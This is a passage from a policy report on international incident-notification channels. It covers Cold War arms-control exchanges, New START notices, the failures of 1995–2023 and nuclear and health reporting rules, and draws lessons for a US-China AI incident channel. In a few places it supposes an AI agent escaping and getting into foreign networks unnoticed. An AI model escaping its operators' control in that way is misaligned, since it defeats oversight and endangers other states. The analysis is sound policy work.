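Article IX required the two sides to meet within a year, and annually after that, to review how the agreement was working. Naval officers ran these reviews and went through photographs and logs of the past year's encounters one by one, so an American captain's complaint about a Soviet destroyer reached somebody who could discipline the destroyer's captain. The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when much other contact stopped. This was probably in part because they dealt with seamanship.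 Officers from both countries held similar views on the subject, and neither government needed to win arguments about it.

The United States and China have a rough equivalent in their working group on maritime safety. The Korea Times reported that the group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, and that the meeting included talks between the people who operate ships and aircraft. The two militaries were also trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress had been slow because American officials disagreed among themselves.

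Washington and Moscow needed a different forum for arguments about treaties. On 26 May 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Article XIII of the treaty provided for a Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments set up that December. Each appointed a commissioner, a deputy and a small staff. The commission had to meet at least twice a year, and either commissioner could ask for an extra session. Its proceedings were private, and neither side could publish them without the other's consent.

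The commission's job was to consider questions about compliance and any "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". In 1973, for example, American satellites picked up Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design, which might have held missiles above the agreed number. The American commissioner asked about them. His Soviet counterpart replied that they were launch-control posts, and American intelligence analysts later concluded that he was right. The Soviet side complained in turn that satellites could not see through the large shelters the US Air Force had placed over its silos during construction work. The Air Force eventually made the shelters smaller.

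In both cases, one government had noticed something odd and could ask the other about it without making a public accusation. Privacy made it easier to give an embarrassing answer or change a practice. It also made it hard for legislators and journalists to tell whether the commission was solving problems or hiding them, and American critics of arms control later accused it of hiding them.

### An office on duty and a standard message

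By the mid-1980s the two governments had several duties to notify each other but no office that specialised in sending the notices. On 15 September 1987 they agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, and the centres began work the following spring. Their satellite circuits and fax machines were much like those of the modernised hotline but separate from them. The governments kept the hotline for their leaders.

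Duty officers at the centres in Washington and Moscow receive messages, acknowledge them and pass them to the right people. They don't negotiate about them, because the two governments did not intend the centres to manage crises or replace embassies. The first protocol to the agreement lists the notices that the centres must carry, starting with the missile launches covered by the 1971 and 1972 agreements. It also allows either government to send other messages at its own discretion, as a gesture of goodwill. Staff from the two centres meet at least once a year to discuss how the system is working.

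The permission to send goodwill messages lets the office report events that the treaty's drafters never thought of. Without it, an officer who wanted to report something unusual would first have to find a treaty article that covered it, and her superiors would have to consider what precedent they were setting. An AI version of such a centre would need the same freedom, at least until its founders had learned which events they had failed to list.

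Earlier agreements had covered some strategic missile launches but not all, according to the U.S. State Department. On 31 May 1988, the two governments signed an agreement that closed these gaps. Each government must give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM), regardless of direction. Article I, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, requires these notices to go through the two centres.

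The notice contains the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. Under Article II it remains valid for four days, so a short weather delay does not require a new notice. For a submarine launch, the government only has to name the sea or the quarter of the ocean, because the exact position would give the submarine away. The government gives coordinates for the impact area but can choose how large an area to declare.

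Launch notices show how drafters can weigh what the recipient needs to know against what the sender needs to keep secret. The recipient needs to know that a missile will be launched from a certain region on a certain day and land in an empty stretch of sea. It doesn't need to know the missile's design, the purpose of the test or the submarine's location, so the two governments left these out. The system still depends on someone passing the notice on to the radar crews. Russian officials failed to do this before a Norwegian research rocket was launched in 1995.

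In 1989 the two governments added an agreement on major exercises involving heavy bombers, with notice of at least 14 days.

### New START's running account

New START entered into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. To check compliance, the two governments in effect kept a shared record of each other's forces.

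Article I of the treaty refers the reader to a protocol whose first part contains only definitions (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Both countries had to mean the same thing by a "deployed" missile, because moving one into storage would change the total.

Each government then had to send the other updated figures for its forces within 30 days of the end of every six-month period. According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the figures included the total number of deployed warheads, separate totals for land-based and submarine missiles, and the number at each base open to inspection. The specialist website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) explains that neither government could publish the other's detailed data. Each could release its own overall totals.

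Between these updates, the governments sent notices of individual changes. If a crew moved a missile from its launcher to a storage site, or a factory finished a new one, the other side's centre received a message. A heavy bomber leaving its home country for more than 24 hours also prompted a notice, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber had its own identification number, so the recipient could match each message to a particular missile or bomber.

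The two countries exchanged 25,449 notices between the treaty's entry into force and 1 February 2023, an average of 5.8 a day. The rate in the first year was similar, at 1,800 notices, or about five a day. Most notices were routine reports that one side had moved, serviced or dismantled a missile.

A Bilateral Consultative Commission took over the role of the old standing commission. The treaty required at least two sessions a year unless the parties agreed otherwise, and the commission had held 19 by February 2023. Each year, it also had to decide how many missile tests the two sides would share flight data from, up to five each.

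Suppose a Russian missile has to go into storage for repairs. A duty officer in Moscow fills in the message for that type of event, with the missile's number and the two locations, and sends it to Washington. An American officer who has read hundreds of these messages understands it within a minute, and an analyst adjusts the running total. A satellite may later photograph the empty launcher. When American inspectors next visit the base, its commander must declare how many warheads each missile carries, and the inspectors choose one missile and count its warheads themselves. At the end of the six months, Russia's new total should have fallen by the right amount. If it hasn't, the American commissioner can ask about the specific discrepancy in private at the next session.

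Each of these arrangements would have been much weaker alone, because the notices kept the six-monthly figures from going out of date within days, and the figures provided the totals needed to interpret the notices. *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, which the State Department issued in 2012, credits "constant communication" with making the process precise and efficient. That is an official's praise for her own treaty, but the inspection record also suggests that the routine worked. In 2011 each side carried out all 18 inspections that the treaty allowed in a year.

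The routine traffic was probably useful in emergencies too, though this is harder to show. It kept the equipment in daily use and trained people on shift, and it gave both sides a long record of ordinary messages, so a strange one would stand out. Russia and the United States were still exchanging notices after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

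### What stopped and what continues

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), he argued that Russia couldn't let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. The U.S. government called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld its own information in stages, according to the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023).

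| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Figures every six months | Sent none after the suspension | Withheld its own from 30 March 2023 |
| Notices of changes to missiles, launchers and bombers | Stopped on 28 February 2023 | Stopped on 1 June 2023 |
| Inspections | Refused an American inspection in August 2022 and has allowed none since | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas from 1 June 2023 |
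| Flight data from missile tests | Refused to discuss an exchange | Provided none from 1 June 2023 |
| Sessions of the commission | Refused to hold any | Proposed an emergency session in March 2023 |
| Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Continued | Continued |

Without the notices, the American government knew less about Russia's nuclear forces. In its report on 2024, the State Department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. Satellites and other national means of surveillance were enough to rule out a large breach, but checking for a small one had depended on declarations and inspections. The department added that even full reporting would not have removed all the uncertainty.

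New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. On the same day, the American and Russian governments agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue that had lapsed in 2021.

Launch notices continued after the treaty ended. On 12 May 2026 Russia tested its heavy Sarmat missile. When a reporter asked whether Moscow had notified other countries, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov answered "of course", and the news agency TASS reported that the United States was among them, according to Vedomosti's *Песков: Россия уведомила США об испытаниях «Сармата»* (2026). Brasil 247's *Putin anuncia teste com o "míssil mais poderoso do mundo"*, which also draws on TASS, describes the notice as an automatic procedure that goes through Russia's risk reduction centre.

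In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets. The Russian foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as legally unsound. It also said the appeal did not concern Russia, because Russia already exchanged launch notices with the United States, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). This is a Russian account of Russian conduct, but a ministry rejecting an American request had little reason to disclose that it was cooperating with Washington on the same subject.

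These notices survived when the others did not partly because they also benefit the sender. A government that gives notice of a test launch protects itself, because it doesn't want anyone to mistake the test for an attack. The State Department describes most of the New START notices as a means of verifying the other side's compliance, so a government that sends one mainly helps its rival. The legal form probably helped too, because the 1988 agreement is separate from any treaty that limits weapons, and Russia could suspend New START without affecting it. The American government made the same distinction in June 2023, when it stopped the treaty's notices but expressly continued those on launches and exercises.

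If this explanation is right, Washington and Beijing would benefit from putting urgent notices about AI in an agreement that doesn't also cover tariffs, chip exports or any future limits on models. One pair of countries is weak evidence for a general rule, but a separate agreement has little downside.

### Where the comparison with missiles breaks down

Much of New START's system of exchanges and notices depended on counting objects. A missile has a serial number, stands in one place at a time and takes months to build, so a notice that a particular missile has moved to storage is meaningful. An AI model is a file that a company can copy in minutes, run as thousands of copies in several countries and alter overnight with more training. It would be hard to say which of these events had changed the number of models, or what that number was. Governments could count data centres, which are large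 and visible from above, but overhead photographs don't show which models are running inside or what they are doing.

Washington and Moscow could also check every launch notice. Moscow would tell the Americans that a missile was due to launch from a certain area on a certain day, and American satellites would then detect the launch. After a few dozen launches, the Americans knew how reliable the notices were. They would also have noticed a launch without a notice, which gave Moscow a strong reason not to skip one. Beijing could rarely check an American notice about an escaped AI agent this way. If the company caught the agent before it reached any Chinese network and Washington kept quiet, Beijing would probably never find out.

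The 1971 agreement depends much less on counting. Its duties to report unexplained incidents and signs of interference with warning systems, and to avoid actions that could be misread, would apply to AI with only a few changes of wording. But Washington and Beijing would first have to define an "AI incident", whereas the phrase used in Article 2, "possible detonation of a nuclear weapon", needed no definition.

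## When have notification channels failed, and why?

Between 1995 and 2023, governments failed at least six times to warn or answer each other when it mattered. In each case, officials either did not send a notice, did not pass it on within their own government, did not answer it, or had orders to stop talking to the other side. Broken equipment caused none of these failures. Better design can prevent some of them but do very little about others.

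### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 21 December 1994 the Norwegian foreign ministry sent the embassies in Oslo a letter about three research rockets. Scientists planned to launch them from Andøya, off Norway's northwest coast, between 15 January and 10 February, at any time from 5 a.m. to noon. The ministry gave coordinates for the areas where each stage would fall, advised shipping to take note of them, and added that no reply was necessary.

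One of the three rockets, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was bigger than any of the 607 research rockets Norway had launched since 1962. The letter mentioned the four stages but not that Norway had never launched a rocket like it.

The Black Brant rocket took off at dawn on 25 January to study the northern lights. *NATO Expansion* (Roberts, 1998), a speech to the US Senate, reprinted the journalist David Hoffman's reconstruction of what followed. Russian radar operators saw what could have been a missile from an American submarine, five or six minutes away from Russia's submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula. "We were not informed," the commander of the radar forces said afterwards. The operators knew they might be reprimanded for a false alarm, but they reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination, and a general on duty passed the report up. An alert then went off on the three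 briefcases that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff could use to permit a nuclear strike. To retaliate before enemy missiles landed, a Russian president had about eight minutes to decide.

Experts disagree about how dangerous this was. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, rated the danger at three out of ten in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020). He said that the alarm was very unlikely to have reached President Yeltsin and that Russia's system is not designed to launch anything in response to a single missile. He found it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. Yeltsin had a motive to publicise the briefcase, because the war in Chechnya was making his armed forces look weak. But even if Podvig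 is right, the radar crews lacked information that Norway had sent out five weeks earlier.

There are several explanations for what happened to the letter. It may have got lost in the Russian bureaucracy, although earlier notices had reached the crews. An unnamed Russian general told the press that diplomats had taken the sentence about shipping literally, so they informed sailors and not the military. A third possibility is that officials filed the letter properly without noticing that this rocket was much larger than the others. That would be a problem for anyone designing a system of notices, because routine messages are supposed to make an unusual one stand out, and here officials may have stopped reading closely after hundreds of harmless launches.

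### The collision near Hainan, 2001

On Sunday 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan with its crew of 24. Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) and the participants interviewed in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026) supply most of this chronology:

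| Beijing time | Event |
|---|---|
| A few weeks earlier | The American defence attaché warns the Chinese military that its pilots are flying dangerously close |
| 1 April, 9:07 | The aircraft collide about 104 km from Hainan |
| 9:33 | The EP-3 lands at a Chinese military airfield |
| During the day | The US embassy telephones the Chinese foreign ministry, which does not take its calls |
| About 21:00 | The ministry asks to see the American ambassador urgently |
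| About 22:00 | China announces the collision and blames the United States |
| 3 April, about midnight | The defence attaché meets the crew for the first time |
| 5 April, morning | Secretary of State Colin Powell sends a conciliatory letter to a Chinese vice premier |
| 12 April | The crew leaves China |

The United States and China already had a link between their presidents and an agreement for consultations on military safety at sea and in the air, both dating from 1998, but the Americans got no answer through either that Sunday. According to The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part II*, senior officials in Washington were still struggling to communicate with their Chinese counterparts on 5 April, and the Pentagon was still suggesting that the maritime agreement might provide a basis for discussing the collision.

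The Chinese government seems to have been silent because it didn't know what to say. Admiral Dennis Blair, who then led American forces in the Pacific, told The Wire China that he learned at a Beijing seminar some years later how confused the reporting had been. Officials on Hainan had sent the capital five differing reports of the collision, including separate ones from the navy, the army, the party and the governor. Chinese participants confirmed to him that the leadership hadn't worked out what to do. Ambassador Joseph Prueher thought that Chinese officials wanted a plan in place before they spoke to anyone. Mulvenon's *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis* notes that most analysts at the time believed the military controlled the information that reached China's leaders and negotiators. If so, the diplomats could not have given a full answer even if they had picked up the phone.

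Chinese officials could still have confirmed that the crew was alive and that an investigation had begun, which is most of what Washington wanted to know in the first hours. A rule that allowed the foreign ministry to send a short preliminary reply before China had settled its position might have helped, but China's top leaders would have had to approve the rule in advance. Tang, who was foreign minister at the time, writes in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (2009) that the central leadership set both the general line and the tactics, and that President Jiang Zemin did not put Hu Jintao in charge until 4 April.

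Each government had also ignored warnings from the other. Blair never established whether the attaché's complaint about dangerous flying went beyond the officer who received it. Tang writes that China had protested the surveillance flights many times, through many channels, and that the Americans paid no attention.

Two contacts close to Jiang helped Prueher once talks began. Jiang's chief of staff had recommended them, and Prueher had drunk tea with them before the crisis. He went through them when he thought the foreign ministry was not conveying his views correctly. It also helped to stop arguing about fault. The two sides had spent two days on the question before Prueher and Powell agreed to leave it out and call the event a collision. This is decent evidence for Elmgren and Koh's proposal to keep blame out of an AI incident channel, although China still insisted on an apology and detained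 the crew until it had a letter it could describe as one.

### Russian troops around Ukraine, February 2022

The Vienna Document is a set of military confidence-building measures that members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) first adopted in 1990 and last updated in 2011. It is politically but not legally binding on the OSCE's 57 member states, which include Russia, Ukraine and the United States. They exchange data on their armed forces each year and give at least 42 days' notice of large exercises, such as those with 9,000 troops or more. They have also agreed to report hazardous military incidents, and each state has a point of contact for such incidents.

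The document has an unusually exact procedure for questions. If one state sees unusual and militarily significant activity by another state's forces outside their normal peacetime locations, it can ask for an explanation. The other state has 48 hours to reply. If the reply doesn't satisfy the first state, it can call a meeting, which must take place within another 48 hours. Other members can attend.

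Ukraine used this procedure on 11 February 2022, when Russia had well over 100,000 troops near its borders. Russia did not answer by the 13 February deadline. Ukraine then called a meeting, which Russia did not attend, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

Ukraine got no explanation even though the agreement had a trigger, a deadline and a next step, all of which the American and Chinese texts of 2026 lack. No wording could have made a government that was preparing an invasion explain itself honestly. Russia might also have replied with a false statement, like the one its defence ministry made publicly on 15 February that some units were returning to their bases.

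The 48-hour deadline still had some value, since governments learn something when another government promises to reply by a set time and doesn't. They learned little in this case because American intelligence agencies had been warning of an invasion for weeks. Outsiders can see much less of an AI incident, so a missed deadline might be one of the few pieces of evidence they have.

### The Indian missile, March 2022

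On the evening of 9 March 2022, an unarmed Indian missile flew into Pakistan and came down near Mian Channu, about 124 km from the border. It damaged property but killed nobody. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion on 10 March and demanded an explanation. On 11 March, India acknowledged that it had fired the missile by accident and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August, it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures.

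India and Pakistan had plenty of ways to communicate. The officers who direct the two armies' operations have had a telephone line since 1971 and normally speak every week. The governments have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. Other agreements cover large exercises, military aircraft near the border, ballistic missile tests and accidents with nuclear weapons.

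None of these agreements clearly applied. The one on missile tests, signed in 2005, requires at least three days' notice, but only for ballistic missiles, and this was a cruise missile launched by accident. The one on nuclear accidents, signed in 2007, did not fit a missile carrying no nuclear weapon. The negotiators had written a separate rule for each danger they foresaw, and none clearly covered this one. The American and Soviet agreement of 1971 offers another drafting model because it also covered unexplained incidents, though only nuclear ones.

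The lack of a rule requiring notification does not fully explain the delay. An Indian officer could have telephoned his Pakistani counterpart that evening even though no agreement required it. India has not explained publicly why nobody did. Its commanders may have needed time to find out what had happened, or may not have wanted to admit it before they could explain it. Pakistan's restraint was probably due partly to luck, since the missile was unarmed and the two countries were not in a crisis. The line worked when both governments wanted to use it. In May 2025, after four days of fighting, the Pakistani director of military operations called his Indian counterpart and they agreed to stop.

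### Pelosi's visit, August 2022, and the balloon, February 2023

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, arrived in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. On 5 August the Chinese foreign ministry cancelled three sets of military talks: those between theatre commanders, the annual defence policy talks, and the maritime safety meetings. It also suspended cooperation on subjects such as climate change and drugs.

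The ministry's list did not mention the hotline between the defence ministries, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays an SCMP report, says Beijing suspended that too. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to restore it and, according to UA.News, have made limited use of it since.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2009) records that the Chinese military suspended exchanges with the United States in October 2008 and tried to use such suspensions to demand an end to American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing treated talks as something the Americans wanted and it could withhold. The two countries had formally agreed to set up a defence telephone link only eight months before the suspension.

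The Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January 2023, while most of the talks were suspended. It then crossed Canada, and people in Montana saw it on 1 February. The Pentagon made it public the next day. On 3 February the Chinese foreign ministry said it was a civilian research airship that the wind had blown off course. American officials called it a surveillance balloon, and a US fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February.

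After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing refused, and a defence ministry spokesman said publicly that Washington had failed to create the proper atmosphere for a conversation by shooting down the balloon. This refusal was deliberate, whereas in 2001 the Chinese government had no answer ready.

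Earlier in the same episode, Beijing had failed to report the balloon before it reached Alaska. If the Chinese explanation was true, Beijing could have reported an innocent accident at that point, and the message would have been more credible than the same explanation six days later, after the Americans had announced the intrusion. The bodies that operated the balloon may not have told the foreign ministry in time, much as an AI company might not tell its government about a runaway agent. If the explanation was false, nobody in Beijing would have wanted to send a notice.

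### The seat-belt argument

Chinese officers and scholars argue that crisis lines encourage the United States to take risks near China. American accounts often treat this argument as an excuse. The Chinese compare the lines to a seat belt for a driver who likes to speed. The United States sends ships and surveillance planes close to China's coast, and China sends its own to meet them, which makes accidents likely. If a crisis line makes those accidents less dangerous, the Americans can carry on and perhaps come closer. In the Chinese view, the Americans should prevent collisions by staying away.

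The argument is at least as old as the EP-3 crisis. Tang wrote in his memoirs that the collision "seemed accidental, but actually it had a certain inevitability to it", in The Wire China's translation. His first reason was that American reconnaissance along China's coast had never stopped. General Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, gave a blunter version at a security conference in Singapore in June 2023. Asked about a near-collision between American and Chinese warships, he recommended the maxim "mind your own business" and said that foreign ships and aircraft should not come close to other countries' territory.

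Chinese opinion varies. Shen Dingli, who was at Fudan University in Shanghai during the EP-3 crisis, told The Wire China that international law prohibited neither the American reconnaissance flight nor China's sending aircraft to observe and "pressure" it. Song Zhongping, a military commentator, said in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that the two militaries needed to keep refining their rules and improving communication, because an unintended incident could have wider consequences.

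The United States replies that the flights are lawful and will continue whether or not the two governments have a phone line. Blair said he knew from the start of the EP-3 crisis that the United States would not give them up. It paused them for about two months and then resumed them with fighters nearby, and in his judgment Chinese pilots immediately flew with much better discipline. In the summer of 2026, Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, made the usual argument in *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy* that open lines reduce misperception and prevent miscalculation. He said they should endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics".

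American patrols continued after Beijing suspended the talks in 2022, and so did dangerous interceptions. This supports the Americans on this point, because the patrols should have decreased if fear of an accident had been restraining them. But one 15-month suspension can't settle the matter, and the Americans may have expected the talks to resume. The Chinese are right that a safety measure can favour the side that wants to keep taking risks. Smith wanted communication to continue whatever the state of relations, which would require Beijing to give up a means of pressure, and he did not offer to change American conduct in return.

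The argument is weaker for AI because companies in both countries build frontier models and test agents, so either government might have to explain an accident. It would become strong again if one country believed the other was using the channel to excuse reckless releases or cover for cyber operations.

### Military and cyber channels in late 2026

Besides the link between their presidents, the United States and China had four main arrangements for military and cyber incidents before they announced the AI channel:

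| Agreed | Arrangement | What it provides | Condition in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air | Active, with meetings in May and November |
| 2008 | Defense Telephone Link | Calls between the defence ministries | Restored in 2023, with limited use since |
| 2014 | Memorandum on notification of major military activities | Voluntary notice of matters such as new defence policies and exercises | In place on paper, with little public record of the notices |
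| 2015 | Cybercrime dialogue and hotline | Requests for information and help, with ministers reviewing the replies | Lapsed after 2017 |

Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* reports that the telephone link between the two militaries took years to negotiate and moved forward after President George W. Bush raised it with President Hu. The 2014 notification memorandum came with a second one on how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. A year later the two militaries added an annex on using the telephone in a crisis, but all of these arrangements are voluntary.

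The US-China cyber arrangement is the closest precedent for an AI incident channel. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, the two governments agreed to give timely answers to each other's requests about malicious cyber activity coming from their territory. Ministers would meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of replies, and a hotline would handle problems with particular requests. Ministers met three times between December 2015 and December 2016. The first Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed. No single crisis ended the arrangement, which depended on ministers wanting to meet and lapsed when they stopped wanting to as relations worsened.

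China and the United States have resumed the military meetings that China cancelled in 2022. They held the 19th round of their defence policy talks in Washington on 15 and 16 December 2025, according to the Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). A few weeks earlier, the two defence ministers had met in Malaysia and agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems, The Watch reported. Regional commanders resumed talks in late summer 2026 after a two-year break, when the Chinese general responsible for the Taiwan Strait met his American counterpart in Canada, according to The Korea Times.

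The crisis communications working group met in Washington in early November 2026. The US Department of War said the officials discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate (Newsroom America, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). The Chinese defence ministry said they discussed how to carry out what the two presidents had agreed and how to avoid miscalculation (Xinhua, *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S*, 2026). Neither government announced a new procedure. The Americans call the meeting annual, but the Chinese call it the fourth, which means the group has missed several years if the Chinese count starts with its first session in October 2020.

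The maritime group met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November. Global Times reported that the officers in Shanghai reviewed how each side had followed the 2014 rules on encounters during the year and chose topics for 2027. The group's meetings are the most regular of the arrangements between the United States and China. The memorandum on crisis communication that China's foreign ministry announced on 26 September is still unfinished.

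American and Chinese officers talk more than they did in 2023, mostly in meetings arranged weeks ahead. There has been no public test of whether a Chinese official would now respond within an hour to an unexpected call about an accident.

### Which failures could better design prevent?

The six cases involve four kinds of failure, and the balloon involves two of them.

| Case | What went wrong | Could better design have prevented it? |
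|---|---|---|
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Officials did not deliver the notice internally | Probably |
| EP-3 collision, 2001 | China did not answer for about 12 hours | Partly |
| Troops around Ukraine, 2022 | Russia did not answer | No |
| Indian missile, 2022 | India did not send a notice for two days | Partly |
| Pelosi's visit, 2022 | China cut off talks for political reasons | Probably not |
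| Balloon, 2023 | China sent no early notice, then refused a call | Partly for the notice, no for the call |

Failures of internal delivery are the easiest to fix because no one gains from them. Norway and Russia both wanted the radar crews to know about the rocket. If the letter had gone to a duty office that had to acknowledge it and confirm that the radar command had received it, someone would probably have caught a clerk's mistake before the launch. The letter could also easily have said that this rocket was larger than all the earlier ones. Occasional drills can also show whether messages reach the people who need them.

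Better notification rules help when a government stays silent out of confusion. India could have told Pakistan within minutes that one of its missiles was out of control if the rules had covered unexplained events and allowed an incomplete first message. Better rules will not make a government report an accident it would rather hide, especially if it expects nobody to find out. India could not have expected to hide the missile, because it came down near a Pakistani town, but an escaped AI agent might leave few traces.

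The remedy for an unanswered message depends on why it went unanswered. In 2001, a standing crisis team and a short preliminary reply would probably have saved several hours. Blair says Chinese officials at the later seminar proudly described a new system for managing crises. In February 2022 and February 2023, the silence was deliberate. A deadline for replying can show that a government has chosen not to answer, but it can't make that government answer.

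Political suspension is the hardest failure to design around, though some channels survive it. Russia kept sending launch notices after it suspended New START. But China cancelled its maritime safety talks with the United States in 2022, even though they were also narrow and technical, so those qualities don't guarantee that a channel will survive. The likelier explanation is that launch notices protected Russia too, while China saw the maritime talks as a favour to the Americans. An AI channel would therefore be safer from suspension if Beijing also needed it, for instance to learn quickly about American AI agents in Chinese networks.

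## How do nuclear safety, public health and cybersecurity decide what must be reported?

None of the narrow rules between India and Pakistan clearly covered the missile of March 2022. Governments have tried broader wording in other fields. Under the nuclear accident convention, a state must give notice if radioactive material could cross a border and matter to its neighbours. Health officials answer four questions about an outbreak and report it if at least two answers are yes. In cybersecurity, governments have mostly agreed on whom to contact, but each decides when to do so.

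### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government warned nobody abroad. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 km away, and engineers there first looked for a leak at their own plant. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow what had happened. Soviet television announced the accident that evening in a few sentences.

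Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency responded to the Chernobyl explosion by adopting the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) five months later. A government must give notice of an accident that has released radioactive material, or is likely to, if the material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could affect radiological safety in another state. The duty may therefore apply to a plant that has lost its cooling but leaked nothing, though it doesn't cover a fatal accident whose effects stay inside one country.

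The convention covers reactors, fuel plants, waste stores, shipments of nuclear material, medical and industrial isotopes, and isotopes that power spacecraft, but not nuclear weapons. States "may notify" each other of accidents outside its scope, but they don't have to. The convention applies to private operators as well as state ones, so a government can't withhold a report because a company owned the plant. An agreement on AI would need the same clause.

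The government sends its notice in two stages. It must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any states that may be affected what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It then "promptly" sends fuller information, including the facility involved, the "assumed or established cause", the makeup of the release, the weather, radiation readings and any protective measures. The government has to send only what it knows at the time, and it adds to this at intervals until the emergency ends. It can mark information as confidential. It must answer affected states' questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. Every party must keep a contact point available at all times.

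The government that had the accident also judges whether it has to report it. The convention doesn't specify what radiation level makes a release significant for another state, or how many hours "forthwith" allows. Governments can take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any of them can opt out of this when joining. China opted out on the day it signed. In the same declaration, which the IAEA published, it agreed to apply the convention provisionally before ratifying it because nuclear safety was urgent. China was willing to accept a duty to notify as long as no court could rule on how it carried out that duty.

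A country can lose food exports and public support for its reactors by reporting a nuclear accident. In May 1986 the European Community suspended imports of many fresh foods from eastern Europe, including from countries that had only been downwind of Chernobyl.

There is little evidence about whether states comply with the convention, because large accidents are rare. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that there had been an accident and no other state reported one. The levels over Europe were too low to harm anyone's health, so even a government that knew it had caused the release could have argued that the convention didn't require a report.

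### Four questions about an outbreak

Until 2007, governments had to report only a few named diseases to the World Health Organization (WHO), such as cholera and plague. SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, was not on the list when it spread from China in 2003. The epidemic pushed WHO's members to finish a decade-long revision of the rules. They agreed on the present International Health Regulations in 2005, and these took effect in 2007.

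The regulations still name four diseases that a government must always report: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. For everything else, officials use a flow chart in Annex 2. WHO's *Reporting events* gives its four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
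4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO. Officials don't need to know the cause, and the event doesn't have to be an infection, since WHO explains that notifiable events can have any origin or source. Nobody needs to have died, either. An unusual cluster of mild cases near an international airport could qualify. The last question is about other governments' reactions, so officials must take a likely overreaction abroad into account.

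A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify WHO. Under the UK government's protocol, a national focal point makes the first judgement together with disease experts. For a confirmed case of a disease that Britain must always report, the focal point also needs the health ministry's approval. It may discuss a strongly suspected case of such a disease with WHO before it has a laboratory result.

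As with nuclear accidents, the government itself judges whether it must report an event, but WHO does not have to wait for that report. WHO can take reports from other sources, such as journalists, doctors or its own staff, and ask the government to verify them. The government then has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

At the request of WHO's members, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response investigated how the world had handled COVID-19. The table applies the four questions to what was known around 31 December 2019. Most of the evidence comes from the panel's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021). The case count is from *Influence of Strategic Crisis Communication on Public Perceptions during Public Health Crises*, which draws on a Chinese government white paper.

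| Question | Evidence at the time | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | 27 people had pneumonia, and patients were not responding to the usual treatment | Yes |
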